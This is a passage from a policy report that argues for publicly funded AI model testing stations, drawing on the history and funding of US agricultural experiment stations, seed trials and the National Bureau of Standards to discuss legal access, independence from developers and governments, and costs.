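The European Union has the strongest existing version of the legal route. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model through its API (the interface that other software uses) or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group that supports the change, draft rules specify that this includes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the computers it runs on, and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. If the final rules keep this wording, the Commission will have a legal right to the access that Altman offered voluntarily.

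The right belongs to the Commission, not to universities. But the act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation, so a testing station could do this on its behalf. The station would then depend on the Commission for its questions and perhaps for permission to publish.

Another European law, the Digital Services Act, comes closer to giving researchers a right of their own by letting approved researchers obtain data from the largest online platforms. Researchers must show that their request is necessary and proportionate to the research, and a company that objects can propose another way to meet it. Kalkar and colleagues want similar rules for AI verifiers, with a neutral arbitrator whose decision would bind both sides.

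Their proposal also covers developers that stall. Before testing begins, the evaluator would write down its questions, its methods and the evidence it needs. If the company withheld that evidence, the evaluator could report "insufficient evidence" as a finding, so refusing access would not produce a clean report. A written plan would also have exposed the seed companies' habit of blocking bad results, because readers could have seen which planned trials were never published.

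No enacted US law described so far gives a public university the right to test a frontier model. Scientific American's editors suggested such a right for seed in 2009, when they called for the EPA to approve new seed for sale only if independent researchers had unrestricted access to products on the market. A state could adopt a similar rule for AI, as Nebraska did for tractors, but a developer might respond by withdrawing from the state.

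A government could take a more modest step through its own purchases. Brundage and colleagues recommend that public buyers require audits of the frontier AI they purchase. A state's contract for AI in its offices could also allow its testing station to test the model, try to break the safeguards and publish the results. The developer could refuse the contract, but it would lose the state as a customer.

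### If a developer objected

A developer whose model comes last in a station's planned comparison may want to stop its publication. If the station tests at the developer's invitation, the developer could end the test, or at least decline to renew the arrangement. Under the usual terms for embedded evaluators, the developer might also have a right to see the report first and ask for redactions.

If the station had bought its access, the developer would have to close the account or threaten to sue to stop a test. Doing either to a public university would be awkward, particularly if other stations had already run the same test. In 2009, publicity helped get the seed companies to change their policies within months. But publicity works only when somebody is willing to complain, and most of the 24 seed scientists were afraid to do so under their own names.

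A station could therefore test released models mainly by buying access, provided a safe harbour protected its staff and accounts. It should keep records of the models' answers so that it can publish them even if it loses an account. It could rely on access to unreleased models over a company's objection only if the law required the company to provide it. That law would also have to specify who is responsible for keeping the model secure at the station.

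Developers can influence a station without raising objections. Adan and colleagues cite research by Meredith Whittaker on scientists who depend on industry resources and feel pressure to avoid findings that might cost them access later. Entry fees can create the same pressure. A station that relied on invitations for early access and bought all other access could reduce this risk by never making its main published comparison depend on an invitation. A developer could then withdraw early access to its next model, but the station could still test that model on the day of release.

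## Independence from governments and local interests

Public funding makes a testing station less dependent on developers, but the station must then please a legislature, a governor or a university president. A local industry pressured economists at Iowa State College in 1943, and a new presidential administration pressured the National Bureau of Standards in 1953. The people who ran the Iowa corn test also had their own entries in it.

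### Butter and margarine in Iowa

In April 1943, when the army was short of dairy products, a doctoral student at Iowa State College named Oswald Brownlee published a 35-page pamphlet on how to provide more. Iowa was the country's second-largest dairy state. Brownlee suggested, among other things, that households eat more margarine and less butter, and wrote that margarine "compares favorably with butter both in nutritive value and palatability".

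Brownlee had strong backing. *The Butter-Margarine Controversy and "Two Cultures" at Iowa State College* (Seim, 2008) recounts that the US Secretary of Agriculture had asked the college for a series of pamphlets on food policy, and that the Rockefeller Foundation was paying for the series. The college president, Charles Friley, had endorsed the plan. Each pamphlet went through at least six rounds of revision.

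About 125 dairy representatives met the college's administrators in May. Friley told them that the right to publish facts was not open to debate. One creamery association wanted the college to recall the pamphlet and dismiss its authors. Friley appointed six faculty members and six dairy representatives to check it paragraph by paragraph, and in July all twelve recommended retraction. Theodore Schultz, who headed the economics department and sat on the committee, later explained that the dairy members had come with instructions to accept nothing else. The faculty members hoped to repair relations.

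Schultz had already admitted that the pamphlet needed clarification and more documentation. But Karl Brandt, an economist at Stanford, found Brownlee's analysis unbiased and largely correct. Robert Buchanan, the director of the experiment station, explained the retraction more frankly, writing that the dairy farmers were "a large clientele" and that the college needed to work amicably with them.

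Friley then removed the only social scientist from the editorial board of the college press and made a professor of animal husbandry its chair. He also rejected a second pamphlet, on wartime government, after a review committee had unanimously approved it. Schultz resigned in September and went to the University of Chicago. Sixteen of the college's 26 economists had left by 1945.

A revised edition of Brownlee's pamphlet appeared in May 1944, after national magazines had ridiculed the college and the American Association of University Professors had threatened to investigate. In its archive, Iowa State University, as the college is now called, describes the new version as more to the dairy industry's liking, but Seim found that dairy representatives still asked the college not to publish it. Both accounts could be right, because Brownlee had softened his wording but still described margarine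 as nutritious and cited more evidence for it. The revision took nine months, and a finding about a frontier model would be nearly useless to buyers after that long.

Brownlee was giving policy advice, which is easier to attack than a table of yields, but the sentence that angered the dairy industry compared two competing products, as a testing station would.

A state that hopes to attract a developer's offices or data centres would have a similar reason to put pressure on its testing station. Many states already offer tax breaks for data centres, which is evidence of a motive but doesn't show that any state has interfered with a tester. The pressure would vary by state. Iowa's dairy representatives valued their industry at more than $100 million a year to the state, while a frontier developer employs few people in most states. A station in a state without a large AI employer would face less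 pressure, unless a developer was considering building there.

### The battery additive

In the late 1940s, NIST was called the National Bureau of Standards and already belonged to the Commerce Department. During those years a California businessman, Jess Ritchie, began selling AD-X2, a powder he claimed could revive dead car batteries. The Bureau's chemists found that it was mainly sodium and magnesium sulfates, much like the additives the Bureau had been condemning since 1925.

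Allen Astin, the Bureau's director, tried to settle the matter in 1952 with a test based on Ritchie's procedure. The Bureau treated half the batteries with AD-X2, and only Astin knew which ones. The powder made no difference. Ritchie then objected that the Bureau had changed a rule about when to replace some of the acid with water. According to *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, an official NIST history, Astin believed Ritchie had agreed to the change, but they had put nothing in writing.

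In February 1953 the Post Office, relying on the Bureau's findings, ordered a stop to Ritchie's mail on grounds of fraud. Sinclair Weeks, Commerce Secretary in the new Eisenhower administration, had been a director of a company that used AD-X2 and liked it. At Weeks's request, the Post Office suspended its order after three days. In early March an assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, stopped the Bureau from giving the public any information about battery additives. A Commerce official told the Bureau to burn every copy of its circular on the subject, then settled for locking them away. Later that month Sheaffer asked Astin to resign.

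Weeks told senators that the Bureau was not objective enough because it ignored "the play of the market place". He argued more persuasively that an unfavourable result from the Bureau could bring the power of the whole government down on a small company. A public tester should therefore use careful methods and let companies reply, but that risk hardly justified removing the director.

As many as 400 of the Bureau's staff threatened to resign. Some of its scientists were developing guided missiles, so their departure would have hurt national defence. Weeks also wanted the National Academy of Sciences to review the battery tests, but its president refused unless Astin stayed. Weeks gave way in April and formally reinstated Astin in August. The Academy's committee reported in October that the Bureau's battery testing was excellent and that AD-X2 was without merit.

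The historian Martin (2025) argues that the scientists' victory was political rather than factual. Astin kept his job, but the Post Office still cancelled its order against Ritchie, who went on selling AD-X2. As far as NIST's historians could determine, the Commerce Department never lifted its ban on the circular, and the Bureau eventually stopped testing commercial products.

Democrats had also put pressure on the Bureau. Its previous director had written a letter correcting magazine articles that praised a waterproofing paint called Aquella, and more than 20,000 people had asked for a copy. In 1946, the governor of Georgia complained on behalf of people who wanted to sell the paint, and Commerce Secretary Henry A. Wallace, the corn breeder, retracted the letter. The Bureau then sent out a summary of its experimental results instead.

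### When the testers compete

The early organisers of the Iowa corn test do not seem to have favoured Wallace, but by 1934 the conflicts of interest were greater. The state experiment station and the US Department of Agriculture both helped run the test and also entered it together. Robinson and Bryan, who wrote the official report, each worked for one of these two institutions. The institutions' joint entry, Iowa Hybrid 13, won the top trophy. Wallace was Secretary of Agriculture by then, so his department was helping to judge hybrids from the company he had founded while competing against them.

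The organisers gave every entry a number, sealed the list of owners' names in a bank in Ames after planting, and opened it only after calculating the results. They also assigned entries to plots largely at random.

These precautions made it hard to favour an entry on purpose, but the choice of fields could still affect the results. Iowa Hybrid 13 yielded 19% more than the average for hybrids entered across southern Iowa. Drought had destroyed one of the three southern fields, and its lead came largely from the field at Ames, the college's town, where it beat the average in its class by 45.5%. In the other surviving field, a commercial hybrid came first. Nothing suggests cheating, but breeders at Ames may have produced corn that suited the conditions there. An AI testing station that had helped to build a model could give that model a similar advantage by writing test questions like those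 used to train it.

Numbering the entries does not always hide their identity either. For the 1923 test, Wallace and a friend chose a hybrid called Copper Cross, partly because its colour would set it apart from other corn, according to Visit Altoona's *America's First Acre of Commercial Hybrid Seed Corn*. Anyone who knew the hybrid could have recognised it in the field. Human graders may likewise recognise an AI model by its writing style.

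Robinson and Bryan named only the entrants whose corn yielded more than the average for its class. The others received their results privately. This spared seed companies embarrassment, and it would also have spared the station if its own hybrid had not beaten the average. A testing station that enters its own model should have to publish every score.

### The federal testing framework of 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order told national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and design a framework for developers to voluntarily submit models before release. The government would have up to 30 days with a model, compared with 90 in a leaked draft, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*, a discussion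 on the forum LessWrong. The order stated that it did not create any licensing requirement.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare reports in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Brennan Center (2026) calls the measure a chaotic ban on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

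Meanwhile, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of US companies at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treats both cases as evidence that the voluntary programme was really a system of compulsory approval.

The Foundation attributes the action against Fable to security fears. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the real cause may have been the administration's long dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. This is unproven, but in August a federal court in California found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic's speech by designating the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld a parallel designation in September, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

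Published test results might help outsiders judge such disputes, but the framework is secret. The administration reportedly completed it in early August, according to the Center for American Progress. In November, officials were still refusing to release information about it, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

The government has good reasons to keep test questions secret, including that attackers could learn from them, but it is also keeping the rules secret. Most staff at AI companies have no security clearance, so they cannot read classified rules that affect their work. A developer cannot tell whether officials are treating it the same as its competitors, and the public cannot tell whether a delayed model failed a test.

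Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a pattern of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that this administration prefers to govern through broad executive discretion, in AI as elsewhere.

A federal testing station inside the Commerce Department would therefore be in a harder position than Astin's Bureau. Officials in 1953 wanted the tester to be more lenient, but today the same department might want a favourable report on one company's model and an alarming report on another's.

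### Protecting the director and the results

Astin served at the president's pleasure. A fixed term, with dismissal only for misconduct, would have made him harder to remove, but it might not have protected the circular, which Sheaffer locked up while Astin was still in office. Job security also protects directors who give in to pressure. Friley, for example, remained president of Iowa State for about ten years after the retraction.

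A fixed term offers more protection if the funder cannot dismiss the person serving it. Kalkar and colleagues describe this arrangement at Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on the company's platforms. Meta funds the board through a trust, and a separate group of trustees, who serve fixed terms, must agree before anyone can end a member's contract. A state could require similar consent before its governor or a university president dismissed the head of a testing station.

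The publication of test results also needs protection. The Hatch Act required the Iowa station to publish every three months, but it did not require the station to publish any particular finding. A stronger rule would require a testing station to announce each planned test with its methods and a publication date, then publish the result whatever it was. If the company agrees to the methods, both sides should sign them. A signed agreement might have prevented Astin's dispute about the battery acid.

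The results should also name the product. The Bureau usually reported on a class of products without naming brands, so Ritchie could claim that AD-X2 differed from the additives the Bureau had condemned.

Companies need a way to object to a finding without being able to suppress it. Brownlee offered his critics space to publish a rebuttal alongside his text. Kalkar and colleagues would let a company take disputes about licensed verifiers' findings to a panel of other evaluators, and would leave unresolved disputes on the record. But they would give the full report only to the company and official bodies, while the public would get a statement of the result, its scope and its limitations. That is too little for a public testing network, because readers would have no data that could reveal whether an official had softened the statement.

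Conflict-of-interest rules can deal with the most obvious financial interests. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to step aside if they or their immediate family own shares in the company being assessed, and want to stop verifiers from selling advice to companies they assess. The rule on shares would have kept Wallace from judging hybrid corn, but it would not have applied to Weeks, whose company was only a satisfied customer of Ritchie's. Political and ideological conflicts are harder to define, and Kalkar and colleagues leave them for further research. If a testing station helps to build a model, a station in another state could test that model.

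### Answering to different governments

After Friley rejected their pamphlet, the two men published it in Philadelphia with the help of another organisation. The US Department of Agriculture welcomed Brownlee's work, and Schultz found a job at a private university. None of these institutions depended on Iowa's dairy farmers.

Wisconsin offered less protection because it was also a dairy state. Walter Wilcox, another Iowa economist, had to show he had not been closely associated with the margarine pamphlet before the university's regents would approve his appointment. Having stations in several states protects a finding only if some of the stations are not under the same pressure.

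Independent control also makes it easier to protect a result from suppression. Before Sheaffer could intervene, the Bureau had sent its analysis of battery additives to a committee of the House of Representatives. The head of its photographic laboratory also copied the data behind the banned circular. AI testing stations could routinely protect their results by sending them to each other as soon as they finished a test.

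A second tester can also cause confusion that helps a company. In 1952 scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that AD-X2 had several effects on batteries. A Senate committee presented this in a press release as proof that the product worked, but left out a warning from one of the MIT professors, who could not link the effects to any benefit in normal use.

The MIT team had used much weaker acid than a working battery contains, and the Bureau could confirm only one of the team's eight findings. The Post Office still cited scientific disagreement when it cancelled the fraud order. A shared protocol would have made the difference in acid strength obvious from the start.

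A common federal funder could undo much of the protection that separate governments provide. Suppose three state stations find the same dangerous fault in a model, and each has a 40% chance of giving in to local pressure to hide it. If those pressures are unrelated, the chance that all three hide it is 0.4³, or about 6%. If the stations also share a federal funder that has a 10% chance of silencing them all, the chance that the fault stays hidden rises to about 16%, and adding stations could not bring it below 10%.

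Federal money gives officials that much power only if they can withhold it from one station because of one finding. In 1937 Margaret Reid, an economist at Iowa State, argued in the college's farm magazine that a tax on chain stores would hurt small towns. The Post Office normally carried such publications free, but three years later it ruled that her article was not really about agricultural extension and billed the college for postage. Buchanan had to go to Washington to settle the matter in the college's favour. The sum was presumably small, but a rule about suitable subjects had given a federal official a say in what the college published. A federal grant for AI testing could give officials a similar say if it let them review results before publication.

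Foreign institutes are more independent of the US government, since no US president could dismiss their directors. Germany is planning one, though LawAI notes that the German government has not settled how far its work will extend beyond cybersecurity. But when the United States barred foreigners from using Fable in June, a German institute could have published but not run new tests. American state stations would also have been unable to run new tests once Anthropic withdrew the model from everyone, though they could have used any answers they had already saved to check whether Fable seemed more dangerous than its competitors.

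## Who pays, and for how long

Even if nobody can stop a testing station from publishing, it needs money to pay its staff every year. The agricultural experiment stations have operated since 1887, partly on formula funding, which is public money that a law divides among institutions without making them compete. Many official variety trials rely instead on fees from the companies whose seed they test, so they lose income when companies stop entering.

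### How the Hatch formula works

Congress decides each year how much money the stations receive in total, and the Hatch Act sets only how the states share it. Under *7 USC 361c*, each state starts with the amount it received in 1955. If the total falls below the 1955 level, every state's starting amount shrinks in proportion.

A formula divides anything above that level. A fifth goes to the states in equal shares, 26% follows their rural populations and another 26% follows their farm populations. Nearly all the rest pays for joint research between states. Leaving the joint research aside, a state receives

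extra payment = E × (0.20/n + 0.26R + 0.26F)

where E is the amount above the 1955 level, n is the number of states, and R and F are the state's shares of the country's rural and farm populations. Suppose 50 states share an extra $100 million, and one of them has 2% of the rural population and 4% of the farm population. It gets $400,000 as its equal share, $520,000 for its rural population and $1.04 million for its farm population, or $1.96 million altogether. A state with no farms or countryside would still get $400,000.

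The formula leaves no room for judgement, so a station can't lose its share just because a grant reviewer disliked its last report. Federal officials do keep some influence. USDA must approve each state's plan of work before it pays, according to the department's 2027 budget notes.

States also have to match the federal money dollar for dollar from non-federal sources. If a state raises too little, USDA withholds the difference and shares it among the states that met the requirement. If a state contributes exactly the required amount and then cuts $1 million, its station loses $2 million, which gives the state a good reason not to cut. But a state that contributes $3 for every federal dollar could cut two-thirds of its money without losing any federal funds.

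Another clause stops states from replacing their own money with federal money. If a state cuts its contribution because its federal allotment has gone up, its allotment for the next year falls by the same amount.

### Long life and shrinking budgets

The stations have outlasted nearly every other institution this report might compare them with, but public funding for agricultural research has shrunk. *Investment in U.S. Public Agricultural Research and Development Has Fallen* (Nelson and Fuglie, 2022) reports that it peaked at $7.64 billion in 2002 and had fallen to $5.16 billion by 2019. Both figures are in 2019 dollars, adjusted for the rising cost of doing research. The drop of about a third took spending back to roughly its 1970 level. Spending in 2023 was still 32% below the peak, according to a newer American Enterprise Institute study cited in SAN's *The hidden cost of dwindling agricultural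 research*.

The formula could not have prevented most of this decline because it covers so little of the total. In 2019 the National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA), the USDA agency that distributes research money to universities, allocated nearly $1.1 billion for research. It distributed about 26% of that by formula, including the Hatch money. This roughly $285 million was less than 6% of all public spending on agricultural research.

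Dan Blaustein-Rejto of the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, told SAN that the states seem to account for the largest part of the decline. He also said that states often contribute more than the match requires, which would explain why the requirement did not stop them from cutting their contributions.

Congress provided $265 million in Hatch Act funding in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026. If research costs rise by 3% a year, that amount buys about 6% less research in the third year than in the first. A law that set up AI testing stations could tie their funding to research costs, although a later Congress could still provide less.

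The decline came despite evidence of high returns. Nelson and Fuglie cite research showing that each dollar of public agricultural research from 1900 to 2011 produced about $20 in benefits to the economy. That figure covers all kinds of research, including crop breeding, so it doesn't show that variety trials have equally high returns. Philip Pardey, an economist at the University of Minnesota, told SAN that the political difficulty is the long wait for results, since a new crop variety can take up to a decade to develop. An AI testing station would produce results much sooner, but it might still struggle to show legislators who had benefited, because a buyer who avoids a bad model has no loss to report.

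### The proposal to end formula funding

In April 2026 the White House proposed no funding for the Hatch programme in fiscal 2027. USDA argued in its budget notes that competitive grants based on merit have "greater potential for accountability" and serve national priorities better, and that the federal contribution to agricultural research is small compared with what states, farm commodity groups and others spend. The White House also complained that universities used formula money for "pet projects" such as research on transgender people and environmental justice, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Public Agricultural Research Is Drifting Away From Farm Productivity*.

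The concern about accountability is serious because a bad station receives its formula funding as reliably as a good one. Stations' priorities can also shift. The Breakthrough Institute notes that agricultural stations devoted about two-thirds of their research to farm production in the 1970s and 1980s, but devote only about half today. An AI testing station with a guaranteed income might likewise move away from routine tests, which are dull to repeat, towards research that wins its staff more academic credit.

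But the proposed budget was mostly a cut. It did not move the Hatch money into competitive grants, and it would also have reduced the main competitive programme, the Agriculture and Food Research Initiative, from $435 million to about $419 million. NIFA's total would have fallen from $1.69 billion to $1.03 billion.

The limited evidence favours formula funding. The Breakthrough Institute cites one of the few studies to compare it with competitive grants, which found that Hatch money raised farm productivity more than competitive money did. The Institute suggests that universities can invest in field sites and long experiments when they know the money will continue, and that their research leaders understand local soil and pests better than distant administrators do. One study is limited evidence, but both explanations would also apply to testing stations.

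Congress had already rejected a similar plan. For fiscal 2026, the administration asked to cut NIFA by $642 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Congress instead kept Hatch funding at $265 million in a full-year agriculture budget, passed as part of *Public Law 119-37* (U.S. Congress, 2025). The law took effect on 12 November 2025, six weeks after the fiscal year began.

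A House committee again proposed $265 million in Hatch funding for 2027 (Indigenous Food and Agriculture Initiative, 2026), in a bill that would cut total spending on agriculture and related agencies by 1.4% (House Appropriations Committee, *Agriculture, Rural Development, Food and Drug Administration, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*). The full House has since passed the bill (Seed Today, *House approves FY27 agriculture spending bill*).

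The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own version on 10 November, so the two chambers still had to agree on a final text well after the new fiscal year began. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) cites a stopgap law that has kept the government running in the meantime. Such laws usually let agencies keep spending at the previous year's rate. That protects the stations from a sudden cut but gives them little basis for offering anyone a three-year job.

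The Hatch programme is probably resilient partly because every state has a station, so every senator has one to defend. With a network of five AI stations, only ten senators would have one in their state. Spreading the same money over 50 states would win more support in Congress, but it would leave most stations too small to test frontier models.

According to the budget notes, NIFA plans to follow new government-wide guidance that bars using federal money to publish research results unless a statute specifically requires publication or a federal agency approves it in advance. The Hatch Act requires its stations to publish. A law for AI testing stations should include the same requirement. Otherwise, the stations might need permission from federal officials to spend money on releasing a result.

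### Project grants

Competitive grants do have advantages. Expert reviewers can turn down weak proposals, and universities outside the land-grant system can apply. A grant would be a sensible way to pay for a new kind of test, which may fail and doesn't need to run forever.

Competitive grants are much less suitable for testing every new model as it appears. The Breakthrough Institute reports that the Agriculture and Food Research Initiative provided only 19% of the money that applicants requested in 2022 and 2023. More than 70% of the applications that the initiative's reviewers recommended got nothing because the budget was too small. A testing station that depends on three-year grants, with an even chance of renewing each one, has only a 25% chance of running for nine years without a break. All twelve of the African evaluation projects faced this risk of interruption.

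### When entry fees pay for the trial

The organisers of a variety trial earn the same entry fee whether a hybrid comes first or last, so a single fee gives them no reason to cheat. But they depend on companies entering again.

Companies can leave a testing network quickly, as they did at the University of Illinois, which has run crop variety trials since 1934. In 2021 it tested 197 corn hybrids from 20 companies and 247 soybean varieties from 27, and those numbers had been stable for three or four years, according to AgriNews' *Variety testing*. In 2025 it tested 40 corn hybrids from six companies and 77 soybean varieties from 13, according to AgriNews' *Variety Testing provides independent data*. Total entries had fallen by almost three-quarters. The university used 13 soybean sites in 2021 and planned eight for 2025.

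None of the largest seed brands took part in 2025. Clay Harper, a research specialist on the trials, said the absent brands included DeKalb, Pioneer, Asgrow and Beck's. He dropped a separate trial of corn planted after corn because it had only about three entries, too few for a useful comparison. He could not say how few entries would end the whole programme, and he urged farmers to tell their seed companies to take part.

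Farmers who want to compare the leading brands now learn little from the Illinois results, so the remaining companies have less reason to enter. A market leader may have little to gain from a fair comparison anyway, as Pioneer's defeat at Sheldon, Iowa, suggests.

Fees make such a decline worse, because a trial has costs that stay the same however many companies enter. Take an illustrative trial with fixed costs of $240,000 for staff, machinery and analysis, and a further $400 for each entry. With n entries, the fee that covers all its costs is

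break-even fee = $240,000/n + $400

With 400 entries, the fee is $1,000. With 120, it is $2,400. If the higher fee cut entries from 120 to 60, it would have to rise to $4,400. The organisers could hold the fee at $1,000, but with 120 entries they would lose $168,000 a year.

If public money covered the fixed costs, the fee would be $400 no matter how many companies entered, and a company's departure would not leave the budget short. A legislature with only a little money for testing should therefore spend it on the staff and equipment that a station needs every year, rather than on a discount for each entry.

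An AI network that relied on fees would be in a weaker position than a seed trial because there are only about five frontier developers. If each entered four models in a network that costs $20 million a year, the fee would be $1 million a model. If one developer left, the network would lose a fifth of its income unless it raised the fee for the others to $1.25 million. It could still buy access to the missing models and publish their scores, but every developer that complained about a result would know how much money the network would lose if it left.

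### When the company chooses its tester

Seed companies that enter the Iowa trial can't choose who weighs the corn, but before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated the securities they sold. If one agency refused to give a security the top rating, AAA, the bank could go to another that would, as Kalkar and colleagues describe. Agencies that wanted repeat business had a reason to be lenient, and they gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages. Investors relied on the ratings until the housing market collapsed.

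A developer that chooses which evaluator's score to publish can mislead readers even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose three evaluators measure the same model without bias, and each is typically 6 points too high or too low. If their errors are unrelated and the developer publishes only the best score, that score will be about 5 points too high on average.

The voluntary commitments that the White House published in December 2026 use the same arrangement, with each company hiring its own auditor. Having reputations to lose did not stop the rating agencies from failing, though AI developers may care more about their reputations than banks selling mortgage securities did, and a serious failure after a glowing audit would embarrass both the developer and its auditor. California's ban on payments that depend on the result would not have prevented the rating failure either, since banks could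 still have changed agencies.

### Compulsory fees

A law can make companies pay without letting them choose. Kalkar and colleagues' main example is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US public companies. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, public companies must pay an "accounting support fee" to fund the board, and a company that refuses faces legal action. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, approves the board's budget.

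The compulsory fee in this example funds the body that inspects auditors, but companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Copying this arrangement for AI would produce a well-funded inspector of testers, but developers could still shop for a tester.

Kalkar and colleagues therefore go further, proposing that a separate administrator collect fees from AI companies into one fund and that a committee whose members serve fixed terms assign a licensed verifier to each company. The company could object to a verifier with a conflict of interest or the wrong expertise, but it could not pick a replacement. The fund would pay for completed work, whatever the findings. It would also keep a reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original verifier could block its use.

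Other industries have tried parts of this plan. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that support the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their clinical trials. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an outside review of a financial firm at the firm's expense, and sometimes appoints the reviewer itself. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle manufacturers. One committee oversees its research and another reviews it, both independently of the sponsors.

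Voluntary funding is less secure. Meta put $130 million into the trust behind its Oversight Board to cover the first six years, but the board still needs Meta to add money to the trust. A developer that promised to fund AI testing for six years could keep its promise and then choose not to renew.

There is a good argument for charging developers rather than taxpayers. Developers create the risks, know most about them and profit from the models. Kalkar and colleagues add that companies may spend too little on understanding risks that fall on other people. A compulsory fee would make them pay for some of that work. Developers would probably pass part of the cost on to customers, which seems fair, since customers use the models.

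The small number of developers causes difficulties here too. If one of five left the business, the fund might lose a fifth of its income, so it would need a reserve or a rule that raised the others' fees. The companies would also share an interest in persuading Congress to keep the fee low. But no company could reduce its own payment by threatening a station over a result.

Kalkar and colleagues designed their fund for licensed verifiers, partly to avoid burdening taxpayers, but it could also pay public stations. It would work best for them as a supplement to formula funding, because it requires a new federal law and has no track record in AI yet.

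| Way of paying | Who can cut off the money | How long it lasts | Main danger for AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula grants | Congress or a state legislature | One budget at a time, though since 1887 for farm research | Stations get paid even if their tests are out of date |
| Project grants | The agency that awards them | A few years | Testing stops between grants |
| Entry fees | Each developer | Until the next round of entries | Developers with poor scores leave |
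| Developer hires the tester | The developer | One contract | Lenient testers win more business |
| Compulsory pooled fees | Congress, or the body that approves the budget | As long as the law does | A few large companies lobby to keep the fee low |

### What AI institutes receive now

CAISI had about $15 million in fiscal 2026. Congress appropriated up to $10 million of this, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). FedScoop notes that this matched what CAISI had received in the previous two years, although the models had improved enormously. The rest was part of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which CAISI spread over 2025 and 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. CAISI therefore could not count on having a third of its 2026 budget again in 2027.

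Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that the UK AI Security Institute has almost six times as much funding and more than three times as many staff as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). That implies a budget of just under $90 million a year for the British institute. The article also notes that recent safety reports by OpenAI and Anthropic list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. Funding may not fully explain this difference, since in June the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.

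*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration's 2027 request would raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million. The same request would cut total funding for the laboratories of NIST, which houses CAISI, from $844 million to $729 million.

In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorise up to $20 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it, admitting that nobody yet knew exactly how much CAISI needed.

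The Institute for Progress has made the most detailed estimate of CAISI's costs. It puts a limited version, with basic tests of the main risks, at $26 million a year, and a version that could do everything the administration has asked of it at $84 million, which is close to what Britain spends.

The Institute also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain as a share of total government spending. That comparison is not very helpful, because testing a model costs about the same whichever government does it. A country with a budget ten times as large doesn't need to spend ten times as much.

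### What a small network would cost

The Institute's cost model also gives a rough price for a network. It allows about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including benefits and running costs, and one support employee for every six to ten technical staff. It then adds 10% for other overheads, plus 10% of the resulting subtotal for outside experts and 8% for computing.

The cheaper version of a network with five stations and a small shared office has eight technical staff at each station and five in the office, or 45 in total. The more expensive version has 15 at each station and 15 in the office, or 90 in total. It also spends 25% of the subtotal on computing, because tests in which a model works for hours with software tools can use a lot of it. Both versions have one support employee for every eight technical staff, at the same cost per person.

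| Yearly cost, in millions of dollars | 45 technical staff | 90 technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 15.8 | 31.5 |
| Support staff | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Other overheads | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Outside experts | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| Computing | 1.6 | 9.7 |
| **Total** | **about 23** | **about 53** |

A small network would therefore cost between $23 million and $53 million a year. The low end is more than CAISI had in 2026, while the high end is well under the British institute's budget and only a fifth of the Hatch funding.

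These figures could easily be wrong by several million dollars. University salaries may be lower than the Institute assumes, but stations competing with AI companies for staff may need to pay more. Computing costs are harder to predict. The cheaper version leaves each station about $300,000 a year for computing, which might pay for many short question-and-answer tests but not for long agent tests of every new model. Neither version includes the cost of building secure facilities for unreleased models.

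With a dollar-for-dollar match, the federal government would pay between $12 million and $27 million a year, and each of the five states would pay roughly $2 million to $5 million. A compulsory fee on developers could replace some or all of this public money. Even if five developers paid for the entire larger network, each would pay less than $11 million a year.

The stations would also need savings. Congress was six weeks late with the 2026 agriculture budget, and the larger network would spend about $6 million in six weeks. The Hatch Act gives agricultural stations a small cushion by letting them carry unspent money into the following year. An AI station should have the same right, and a reserve large enough to finish the tests it has already announced if Congress or a state legislature cuts its funding.

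## Dividing the work among stations

A network with several stations has to decide which station tests what. The Hatch Act left the agricultural stations largely free to choose their own research, and it gave no federal official the power to make two of them work together.

But plant diseases and insects cross state borders. In 1946 Congress encouraged joint research by setting aside 25% of Hatch funds for regional work, according to Texas A&M AgriLife's *Multistate Presentation* (2024). The directors of the southern stations formed an association that year to plan their shared projects, and the country now has five such associations. A 1998 law turned the regional money into the multistate research fund.

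### The multistate research fund

At least a quarter of any Hatch Act money above the 1955 level must go to research that an agricultural experiment station does with a partner on a problem that concerns more than one state. In 2019 the fund for this research came to $60 million, about a quarter of the $243 million available to the stations, according to the White House budget office's *Payments to Agricultural Experiment Stations Under the Hatch Act*.

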